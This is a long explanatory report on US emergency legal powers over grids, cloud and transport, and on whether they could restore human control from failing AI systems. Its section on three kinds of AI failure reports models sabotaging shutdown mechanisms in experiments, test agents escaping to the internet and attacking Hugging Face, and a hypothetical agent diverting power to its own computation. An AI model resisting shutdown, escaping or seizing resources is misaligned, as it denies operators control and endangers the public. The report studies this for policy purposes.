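# Emergency legal powers over civilian power, cloud and transport, and whether they could take them back from failing AI systems

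## What governments can order in an emergency, and what "taking back control" means

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government holds in reserve for a crisis, and many apply to private companies. Officials can use them to make a supplier fill public orders first, redirect fuel or freight, order a power plant to run or a network to shut down, and occasionally take over a business temporarily. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers for wars, disasters and shortages, when owners might be unwilling or goods scarce, but people on site would still know how to operate the machinery. Artificial intelligence (AI) weakens that last assumption, because when software decides how a service runs, the company that receives a government order may have little control over its own equipment.

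Suppose an AI system schedules the power plants on a regional electricity grid. Every few minutes it forecasts demand and sends each plant an output level, while human dispatchers mostly watch. One winter evening it starts cutting the plants' output as demand climbs, and it routes the remaining power over lines already close to their limits. The government wants human dispatchers to set the output levels again. It has many legal powers. It can demand the company's records, give hospitals priority for electricity or, in some countries, take over the company. But several of these measures would leave the AI system in control of the plants' output.

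### The range of powers

The powers can be roughly ranked by how much they intrude on the operator, the company or public body that runs the infrastructure day to day. A town bakery during a flood can illustrate each one.

| Power | What the government does | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Requires the operator to disclose facts | The council asks how much flour is left and who holds the keys |
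| Rated order | Places an order that the supplier must generally accept and fill ahead of unrated work | Bread for the flood shelter leaves the oven before the hotel's |
| Allocation order | Controls how a supplier distributes or uses materials, services or facilities | Half of every batch goes to shelters, whoever ordered it |
| Direction | Orders the operator to do something or stop doing it | The bakery must bake through the night, or shut down a leaking gas oven |
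| Step-in power | Does the operator's work itself, or appoints someone to do it | The council sends in its own bakers |
| Possession | Takes temporary control of the business or its property, leaving ownership where it was | The council runs the bakery for a month, pays for the use and hands it back |

Few legal systems offer every one of these powers for every industry, and the powers can overlap. An allocation order over the use of a facility, for example, can look much like a direction. The scale's more important limitation for AI is that it measures the burden on the owner, which is a poor guide to who ends up working the controls. Under every power from a demand for information up to a direction, the operator's own staff and software keep running the service. Even possession may change little in the control room if the government keeps the existing staff and systems, as it probably would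 on the first day. A demand for information is the mildest power, but it may be more useful than its rank suggests, because officials would use it to learn who holds the passwords and whether anyone has recently practiced running the grid by hand.

### Reallocation and reclaiming

*Reallocation* changes who receives a service's output while the same operator and software keep running it. *Reclaiming* restores human control over how the service runs, including the ability to remove or bypass its software while keeping the service working. To tell them apart, we can ask who can change how the service runs after the operator has obeyed the order, and whether the service still works.

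Suppose a faulty controller in the bakery's ovens burns the bread. A rated order would get the shelter its burnt loaves ahead of the hotel, and an allocation order would spread them more evenly, but to get good bread, someone has to be able to override the controller and still bake. Similarly, an order giving hospitals first call on electricity may save lives that evening, and a government might be right to issue it first, but the AI would still decide which power plants run.

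The two questions can have different answers, because halting an AI system may not restore the service it disrupted. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI, Perez (2026) imagines an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human involvement) in charge of allocating energy. It diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants take days to recover their capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. A shutdown on this scale has happened, though AI did not cause it. Perez notes that a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

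An abrupt stop can also cause damage. A chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material only while the process runs, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. US workplace-safety law allows a safe and orderly shutdown even when a court halts a dangerous operation.

Putting a person back at the desk also does not guarantee human control. Perez draws on a body of research finding that people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them, and that their attention fades when the process rarely needs them. A dispatcher who approves whatever schedule the software proposes, with no time or data to draw up another, has not taken back control of the grid. To do that, the dispatcher must be able to reject the schedule, send a different one and have the plants follow it.

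### Three kinds of AI failure

A failing AI system here means one that runs or steers a service and malfunctions, becomes unavailable, or acts against its operator's instructions. These faults leave the operator in very different positions.

In the mildest case, the AI malfunctions but the operator can switch it off and carry on. Switching it off does not restore what it has deleted, so the damage can last longer than the fault. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote the environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, a tool in Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Still, the people who run the service keep their authority over it and have their own reasons to repair it quickly.

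A harder case arises when the service cannot run without the AI. The AI may stop when ordered, but the dispatchers who once drew up schedules by hand may have retired, or the grid may now have so many batteries and small generators that no human team could keep up. The operator would be in the same position if a supplier withdrew the AI or a data center failed. Perez found nothing in existing US continuity rules for hospitals, banks and the electricity industry that requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

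The last possibility is an AI that resists or evades the operator. It might disable the mechanism meant to stop it, hide what it is doing, or keep running on machines the operator does not control. Experimenters have produced such behavior repeatedly. In one set of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, and a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios put shutdown resistance at roughly 16%. Neither figure measures how often deployed systems resist shutdown. But the problem can spread beyond the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses before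 it knew where the agents came from.

Resistance has limits, however. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program carries it out. People can revoke that program's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces. But they may not be able to reach every place where the system runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for a system confined to data centers but much harder for one that has spread to personal computers, where finding every copy might be impossible.

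If a government orders the grid company to take the AI off scheduling within the hour and return the work to human dispatchers, the result depends on whether the company can still control the AI and run the service without it. If the company can switch the AI off and has people ready to take over, the order returns the service to human control. Its main legal value may then be to overcome a reluctant management, or to protect the company when customers complain of broken contracts. If the service cannot run without the AI, the same order causes a blackout, or the company reports that it cannot comply. If the AI is evading its operator, the company may obey in good faith, switch off the servers it knows about, and find that the plants are still receiving instructions from somewhere else.

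Powers higher on the scale do not solve this problem. Taking possession gives the government the company's legal rights over its equipment, so it helps most when the company is the obstacle. If a control room has no working manual procedure, it will still lack one after the government takes over. Reallocation orders may also fail. If software decides which districts lose power first, an order to spare the hospitals takes effect only if the software accepts the new priority.

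Officials would rarely know at first which kind of failure they faced. An outage may look like a simple malfunction until, an hour into manual operation, it becomes clear that nobody can run the service by hand. Unless the AI shows signs of resisting, this is a reason to keep it isolated from the plants but available for restart until the human schedule has held for a while.

### How US emergency powers are switched on

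Even when a situation is urgent, no one may use any of these powers until its trigger has been met. A trigger is an event, finding or declaration that the statute requires.

In the United States, the best-known trigger for emergency powers is a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed the act to rein in presidents, who since 1917 had issued broad proclamations that activated standby powers in many different laws. By 1973, a Senate committee had identified some 470 provisions giving the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, most of which lay dormant until a president declared one. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) describes this history.

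Under the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter, the president must specifically declare the emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it. The president must then name the provisions under which officials will act, and no one may exercise powers that depend on the emergency until that happens. Two past declarations gave no one authority to run a utility. George W. Bush's declaration of September 14, 2001 named only nine sections of law, all in the titles on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. The COVID-19 declaration of March 2020 allowed the health secretary to waive certain Medicare, Medicaid and related rules.

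Declaring a national emergency unlocks powers that Congress has already written into other statutes but adds no new ones. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities and to control domestic transportation. But the list has gaps. In 2025 President Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., after a 30-day statutory limit ran out. Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions concerns that police force, so the declaration would not have helped. An official facing a failing AI system likewise has to find a relevant provision and check whether its wording covers scheduling software, a cloud contract or a fleet of vehicles.

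Courts have enforced that limit. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which a president activates by declaring an emergency, gives no authority to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). In 1952 the Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills on emergency grounds. Judges are much less willing to question the declaration itself. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that they often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question, and that nearly 100 of the standby provisions require nothing beyond the declaration. Congress can end an emergency over a president's veto only with two-thirds majorities. A president could therefore declare an AI emergency with few obstacles, and the serious legal dispute would be over what the chosen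 statute permits.

Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in late 2026, but only the president has the power to do so, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened.

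Other statutes set their own conditions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Defense Production Act as a law for securing defense supplies. The Act's core powers do not require a declared emergency, but most of the Act, including those powers, expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Some laws require only a finding by an agency. The Energy Secretary can order generation under the Federal Power Act after determining that an electricity emergency exists. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. Perez notes, however, that when workplace-safety inspectors find an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to halt the work.

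Some emergency powers depend on war or something close to it. The Communications Act's emergency power over wire networks applies only during a state or threat of war. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the government to freeze foreign assets in a declared emergency, but it allows confiscation only when the country is in armed hostilities or under foreign attack, and only of a foreign enemy's property. A domestic scheduling system that goes wrong meets none of these conditions, however much harm it does.

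The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of August 26, comes closest to the opening case, but the threat it declares limits the powers it grants. Issued under the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, it covers foreign-supplied grid equipment, including industrial control systems, with attention to their software and remote access. After making the required risk findings, the Energy Secretary may order companies to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove such equipment already in use, but must first consider reliability, safety, the availability of secure replacements and the continuity of essential service. These powers would not cover an AI scheduler that an American company had built and was running on American equipment. The Secretary could order a company to disconnect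 the software of a foreign-supplied system within the order's scope, but the order does not empower the government to run the grid, so the plants would still need dispatchers able to schedule them without that software.

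## Moving the government to the front of the queue: the Defense Production Act

An AI scheduler that an American company built and runs on American equipment falls outside the August order on the grid, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 can apply to it. The Act's main powers let officials compel domestic companies to serve the government first. Congress passed it to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from expanding missile production to speeding up baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of its seven original titles remain in force. Title I contains the powers to compel companies, Title III lets the government finance new production, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions.

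Federal agencies use Title I routinely. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, cites a Government Accountability Office count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or close to a thousand a day. An official dealing with a failing AI system would find colleagues who know the procedure well. But those colleagues have used it to get goods and services delivered sooner, and have had little reason to care what software the supplier uses.

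### What Title I allows

50 U.S.C. 4511(a), *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president both of the title's main powers. He may require companies to perform any contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of their other work. To secure that priority, he may require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

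Officials can issue an allocation order without buying anything. The agencies' regulations describe three forms: a set-aside reserves capacity for future rated orders, an allotment caps the amount that may go to a particular use, and a directive requires a company to take or avoid particular actions, such as diverting a facility to another purpose. With limited exceptions, the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to comply with every allocation order it receives and forbids it from charging more because of the order.

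Officials have much less experience with allocation than with priority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and that the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials have otherwise rarely used the power since the 1950s, so courts have had few occasions to decide how far it goes.

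The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Restoring electricity to a region after a software failure could qualify even if no military base lost power.

The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot reclaim a service by using a rated order to bring retired dispatchers back to the control room. It could place such an order with a firm that supplies control-room engineers, since that would be a contract for services, but the firm would still have to find people willing to go.

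### The findings that some orders require

Title I restricts when the government may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under section 4511(b), quoted in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), the government must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. It must also find that it cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

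The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them in fewer cases, and the usual rated order does not control a whole market. An agency that ordered processors from one cloud provider would probably need neither finding, while a nationwide program to ration AI chips would need both. It is less clear whether officials would need the findings to ration computing time, because the safeguard covers a "material" and a court might regard rented computing as a service.

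Officials must make such findings about the specific thing they want to control. A July 2026 presidential determination identified recoverable critical minerals as scarce and vital to defense, according to the training company Learn Laws' *Commerce Department Seeks Public Comment on Critical Mineral Data Collection* (2026). That finding would not support an order rationing processors.

A separate provision, Section 4511(c), allows priority orders and allocation to maximize domestic energy supplies if the materials, equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to work such as producing energy or maintaining energy facilities. The government must also find that it cannot reasonably get that work done without using this authority. The provision would suit a utility facing a year's wait for replacement control equipment. It fits the opening case of the winter grid less well, because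 the region had enough power plants and the scheduler was turning them down.

### Which department can act

Presidents rarely issue these orders themselves. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 gives the Department of Energy authority over energy, Transportation over civil transport, and Commerce over most other industrial goods and services, which would include cloud computing. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, calls the executive order the government's "operating manual" for the Act. In general, the departments may use the power, including to issue an ordinary rated order, only for a program that a designated official has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to the national defense.

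President Trump changed the energy arrangements twice in 2026. A March 13 order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the Energy Secretary use the section 4511(c) powers independently of the Commerce Secretary. It also clarified that agency heads can use powers already delegated to them without first sending the president a recommendation under the 2025 energy emergency.

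The second order, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) of September 8, gave the Interior Secretary a role. Interior and Energy may now each act alone on the forms of energy they oversee, and Interior shares the section 4511(c) powers with Energy and Commerce. If Interior and Energy disagree over energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council. The National Security Council also takes part if the dispute involves defense infrastructure or military operations. The order sets no deadline for resolving disputes, which could matter to a power company that has received two conflicting instructions.

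The Department of the Interior then wrote its own procedures. It scheduled an interim final rule for publication in the Federal Register on December 4, 2026, effective the same day, with 60 days for comments afterward. The rule adopts the Energy Department's existing regulations, including the procedures from *Energy Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2011), with minor edits. Interior manages federal minerals and other energy resources, so the Energy Secretary remains the more obvious source of an order for a regional electricity grid. The changes let more officials prioritize energy work but give none of them new access to a control room.

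### From rated order to delivery

A rated order is a purchase order that includes a priority rating, a required delivery date and a statement that the supplier must follow the priorities regulations. Under *Priorities and Allocations*, part of the federal purchasing rules, the rating is either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Orders with the same rating have equal priority, so a new DO order cannot displace a DO order the supplier has already accepted. A supplier that needs goods or services to fill a rated order must generally pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

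Under Interior's rule, a company generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, according to Headwaters Wire's trade report *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). It has two days for certain emergency preparedness orders. Commerce's rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also let an emergency order set a shorter time limit, subject to a minimum. A willing company can accept within minutes, but if a company is reluctant, even the two-day limit would be too slow for a grid that is already failing.

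A supplier must accept a priority order by default. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. 15 C.F.R. 700.13 also permits refusal on five grounds, listed in the 2019 and 2020 editions of the Code of Federal Regulations. The supplier must not discriminate among its customers in using these grounds, and the Commerce Department can direct it to accept the order anyway.

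| Ground for refusal | What it could mean for an AI or cloud company |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | The agency rejects the provider's standard usage policy |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | The agency wants a version of a model that the company has never sold |
| The supplier makes or acquires the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in two years | The agency wants a model that only the company's own researchers use |
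| The buyer, if it is not the U.S. government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A rival cloud company, working on a federal contract, orders processors like its own |
| The order would conflict with certain other Commerce Department rules or orders | Commerce has already committed the same processors elsewhere |

The own-use ground is limited if the supplier has sold some of the item within the past two years. The supplier must then accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold, whichever is greater. A company that had rented out part of a private computing cluster in that period could not withhold the whole cluster.

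Energy and transport companies have less room to refuse. Commerce's rule excuses a supplier from a service "not performed", but the Energy Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) excuses it only from a service "not capable of being performed". The Transportation Department's rule in the eCFR uses the same words as the Energy Department's. Suppose the government orders a power company to have people schedule its plants, which it stopped doing three years ago. Under Commerce's wording the company could reply that it no longer performs that service, but under the Energy Department's it would have to show that its staff could not do it. This is one of the few places where a rated order might help to reclaim a service, but only if the company had kept a manual fallback.

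A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a large cloud provider, but its executives would have reason to fear prosecution. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Section 4557 protects a company from damages and penalties for acts that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act. As Haynes Boone explains, this lets a contractor delay its commercial customers without facing claims for breach of contract. The protection would be less certain if a provider's faulty software destroyed a customer's files while making room for a rated order, because a court would have to decide whether the software or the order had caused the loss.

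### Expiry on December 11, 2026

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress revived the Act until January 30, 2026, then extended it to September 30 through the annual defense authorization law.

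The latest extension came in H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law that replaced the September date in the Act's termination clause with December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) printed that wording in the Senate's text when the House took it up on September 1. The House agreed to it by 370 votes to 48, as the public power association APPA reported, and the president signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, the deadline was six days away. The powers in section 4511 will lapse after the deadline unless Congress extends them again.

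The autumn 2025 lapse gives some idea of what would follow. In Haynes Boone's reading, suppliers still had to perform the rated contracts they had accepted, but agencies could not issue new ones or add a rating to an unrated contract. Agencies could arguably still place orders under an umbrella contract that already had a rating, because this would carry out an existing obligation. An agency that expects to need emergency computing might therefore want such a contract in place before the deadline, though a supplier could dispute that argument.

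Four sections of the Act do not expire, but none of them would let an official place a rated order. They are the liability shield (section 4557), the restriction on using the Act for wage and price controls (section 4514), the rules for voluntary agreements among companies, including agreements for commercial shipping (section 4558), and the review of foreign investments (section 4565).

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031 and narrow the conditions for using Title I. The president can currently use the priorities power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate to the national defense. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service, he could use it only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The bill would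 also expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events and make the director of an interagency committee responsible for more of the coordination. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

Under the bill, an AI failure on the grid would probably not count as a natural disaster or a health emergency, so the president would have to rely on a national emergency. The law does little to stop him from declaring one. He might not need a new declaration, since Interior cited the January 2025 energy emergency as the reason for its December rule, and a White House lawyer could try to argue that the same emergency covers a grid failure. That argument would be harder to make for cloud or transport failures unrelated to energy.

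### The threat against Anthropic

The most prominent attempt to use Title I against an AI company arose from a dispute over contract terms, not a malfunction. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

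The Biden administration had already applied the Act to AI, but with a milder power than the Title I compulsion Hegseth appeared to be threatening. Its order used Title VII to require companies to report on their training activities, the security of their models, and tests designed to make the models misbehave. The Trump administration has since rescinded that order, but a similar demand could help officials find out whether a company can run its service without AI.

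Rozenshtein argues that the legality of the threat depends on whether the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions or wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself would no longer refuse. The first looks like a demand for an existing product on new terms, and the second like a demand for a new product. The government's power to get an existing product ahead of other customers is well established, but its power to make a company produce something new is disputed. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that broader power. Baker himself thinks Congress would have needed to state it clearly and did not.

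The government could argue that lifting the contractual restrictions would not change Claude's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or its abilities. Anthropic might respond to a rated order by invoking a supplier's right to insist on its regular terms, though Commerce can override that right. The government could also use its allocation power, relying on the phrase "upon such conditions". Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

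The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic. Under it, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein reads the Supreme Court's February ruling on emergency tariffs as an application of the doctrine. The government would answer that Congress did speak clearly, since the whole purpose of Title I is to compel companies. That answer is convincing when an agency wants to buy an existing service ahead of other customers, but less so the closer the demand comes to making the company build something.

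Retraining would therefore be harder to defend. The government could argue that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, but courts have been wary of a comparable demand. In one of the cases where the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law. A court might also treat a company's decisions about how its model responds as expression protected by the First Amendment, though that question is unsettled.

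Rozenshtein's distinction is useful, but it leaves open how a court should decide what the product is. A court could look at how much engineering compliance requires. Unrestricted Claude would then be an existing product, because deleting a contract clause takes no engineering, while retraining takes a great deal and would produce a new one. A court could instead look at what the supplier has actually sold, as the own-use rule already does with its two-year test. Retraining, the extreme demand, would still produce a new product, but so might dropping the restrictions, if Anthropic had never sold Claude without them. The Pentagon was most likely demanding only that the restrictions be dropped, so whether it was asking for a new product could depend on which approach the court took.

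An order to run a grid by hand would raise the same difficulty. If the utility's product is electricity, which it has sold for decades, an order for power scheduled by human dispatchers changes only how the company makes it. If the product is scheduling, the company may no longer offer scheduling by humans. The first description seems more natural to a customer, but the second would be more persuasive if the company had to hire and train a new control-room team.

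Courts may never resolve this, because the threat of an order can be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Hegseth was also calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that the military could not do without its technology. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

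### An order for 30,000 processors

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 processors. Customers are using 90,000 of them and 10,000 are idle. An AI system assigns each customer's work to a machine, moves the work if that machine fails, and controls the cooling. Lately the system has been sending work to overheated machines and losing about one job in twenty. A federal agency places a rated order for 30,000 processors to forecast floods.

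| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Processors serving the agency | 0 | 30,000 |
| Processors serving other customers | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Idle processors | 10,000 | 0 |
| Processors run by the provider's AI system | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The provider uses its idle machines first and reallocates the other 20,000 from existing customers, who lose about 22% of their capacity. The liability shield protects the provider from their claims for breach of contract. The agency gets its processors, but if the fault affects all work equally, it also loses about one job in twenty.

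If 75,000 of the busy processors were already filling DO orders, a new DO order for 30,000 could get only the 10,000 idle processors and the 15,000 doing unrated work. The provider would have to offer to supply the other 5,000 on the earliest date it could. A DX order could displace the DO work and get all 30,000 at once.

The agency might regain control of part of the service for itself through an ordinary purchase. Some cloud companies rent "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer installs its own operating software. If this provider already offered them, the agency could order 30,000 on regular terms and use its own program to assign its work. The provider's AI system would still control the cooling and run everything for the other customers.

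If the provider sold no such machines, the agency would need an allocation order with a condition, such as a ban on any of the 30,000 processors taking instructions from the faulty system. There is a respectable argument that the agency could impose such a condition. Section 4511(a) covers facilities as well as services and sets no express limit on conditions. The agencies' regulations provide for directives that forbid the use of particular services or facilities. A condition meant to make the processors reliable enough for flood forecasting would also be closely tied to the reason for allocating them.

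The main argument against it is that the power to allocate covers only who gets what. If a condition could dictate how a company runs its equipment, officials could use allocation to manage almost any business in the country, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would want clearer authorization from Congress. The Act's history supports this narrower reading. Congress originally put the power to requisition property in a separate title, which has expired, and it would have needed that title less if allocation already let the government take over a company's operations.

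A court would probably be most likely to accept a condition requiring the provider to use something it already had, such as last year's scheduling program or a set of manual controls, on the 30,000 processors reserved for the agency. An order to write a replacement from scratch would look much more like the forced retraining of Claude. A condition covering the other 70,000 processors would be harder still to justify, because the agency is not using them. If the government extended the requirement across the industry, it might also have to make the civilian-market findings.

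Even if the condition were lawful, the provider could meet it only if it had a working alternative. The priority power may be more useful here than the allocation power. The government could place a rated order with another company for scheduling software that the company already sells, or for engineers to install it. The provider might be able to place rated orders too, since a supplier filling a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers for what it needs. The replacement would then arrive ahead of other customers' orders, but the provider's staff would still need access to disconnect the old system and time to test the new one before moving 100,000 processors onto it.

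## Ordering power plants, grid operators and data centers to act

A company that fills a rated order still decides how to run its own equipment, but electricity law lets the federal government give orders about running that equipment. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can require a power plant to run, or require a grid operator (the organization that balances supply and demand across a region) to call on particular plants. Section 215A of the same act gives the Secretary a second power, for solar storms and attacks on the grid. The operator's own staff and software carry out orders under both sections.

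### What section 202(c) allows

Under the Energy Department's rules in the eCFR, utilities, municipalities, cooperatives and government agencies may ask for an order. Governors, state utility commissions and state energy agencies may also ask. The department can also act on its own, without notice or a hearing. Orders can come quickly. When the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, asked for one on January 24, 2026, the Secretary issued it at 7:34 that evening.

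Section 202(c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, applies in wartime or when the Secretary determines that an emergency exists. The emergency may come from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, facilities to generate or transmit it, or fuel or water for power plants, or from "other causes". The Secretary may then require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as discretion to require "almost any change" to how the electricity system operates, as long as it is temporary.

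An order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it repeatedly. Other orders have no fixed time limit. If a plant has to exceed its pollution permit to comply with an order, the excess does not count as a violation, even if a court later sets the order aside.

The Energy Department does not pay for any of this. The companies involved negotiate the terms, and if they cannot agree, federal regulators set just and reasonable terms, including compensation. The owner of an expensive plant will usually try to recover its costs from electricity customers.

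### Coal plants and the meaning of "emergency"

The government rarely used section 202(c) until recently. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counts more than 40 orders and extensions from May 2025 to March 2026, more than in any comparable period in the past two decades. Some let plants run harder during storms and heat waves, while others kept plants open after their owners had planned to close them.

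The best-known case is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which has a capacity of 1,331 megawatts, according to S&P Global reporter Rives (2026). Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to retire it on May 31, 2025. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company and the regional grid operator, MISO, to keep it available until August 21, according to Axios' *Michigan order signals next stage of Energy Department's coal support* (2025). Wright has renewed the order six times. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that the latest order runs from November 15, 2026 to February 12, 2027, and also lists orders for plants in Indiana, Washington, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Florida.

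The Florida order shows how loosely the department was using the word "emergency". Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*, reported that the department rated the state's long-term risk as normal but wanted the unit kept open partly to serve data centers that companies might build there.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that approach in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It vacated the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year earlier. The court held that the department must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply", and that the risk must be one the department, rather than the states, has to deal with at once. States decide which plants to build and close, and Michigan's regulators and MISO had both approved Campbell's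 retirement. According to a summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the department had pointed to a possible shortfall without specifying how bad or likely it was, or when or where it might happen. The court wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

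The dispute continues. In June, Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) described challenges to the orders for other plants as on hold until the court decided the Campbell case. On October 26, the department asked for a rehearing, with support from West Virginia and 12 other states, and on November 13 it issued its seventh Campbell order. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reported that environmental groups were "evaluating all legal options". An official drafting an order now should assume that the narrower definition applies, but a rehearing could change it.

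Estimates of Campbell's cost vary widely. At the May 2026 hearing, the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, Inside Climate News reported. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a statement from lawyers for some of the challengers, gives $248 million by June, or $642,000 a day, citing company filings. By November the owner was reporting more than $300 million. These figures may not be comparable, since a net cost would subtract what the plant earned by selling power.

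None of the Campbell orders put a person in charge of the plant's output. In the recent ones, the Secretary told MISO to use "economic dispatch", the usual method of meeting demand with the cheapest available plants, which grid operators calculate with software. If MISO's software had been failing, the order would have added another plant to those it was scheduling badly.

### Data centers' backup generators

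In January 2026 the department began applying section 202(c) to electricity customers' own equipment. On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright wrote to grid operators offering orders that would let them call on private backup generators. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *U.S. Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That is about 26 times Campbell's capacity.

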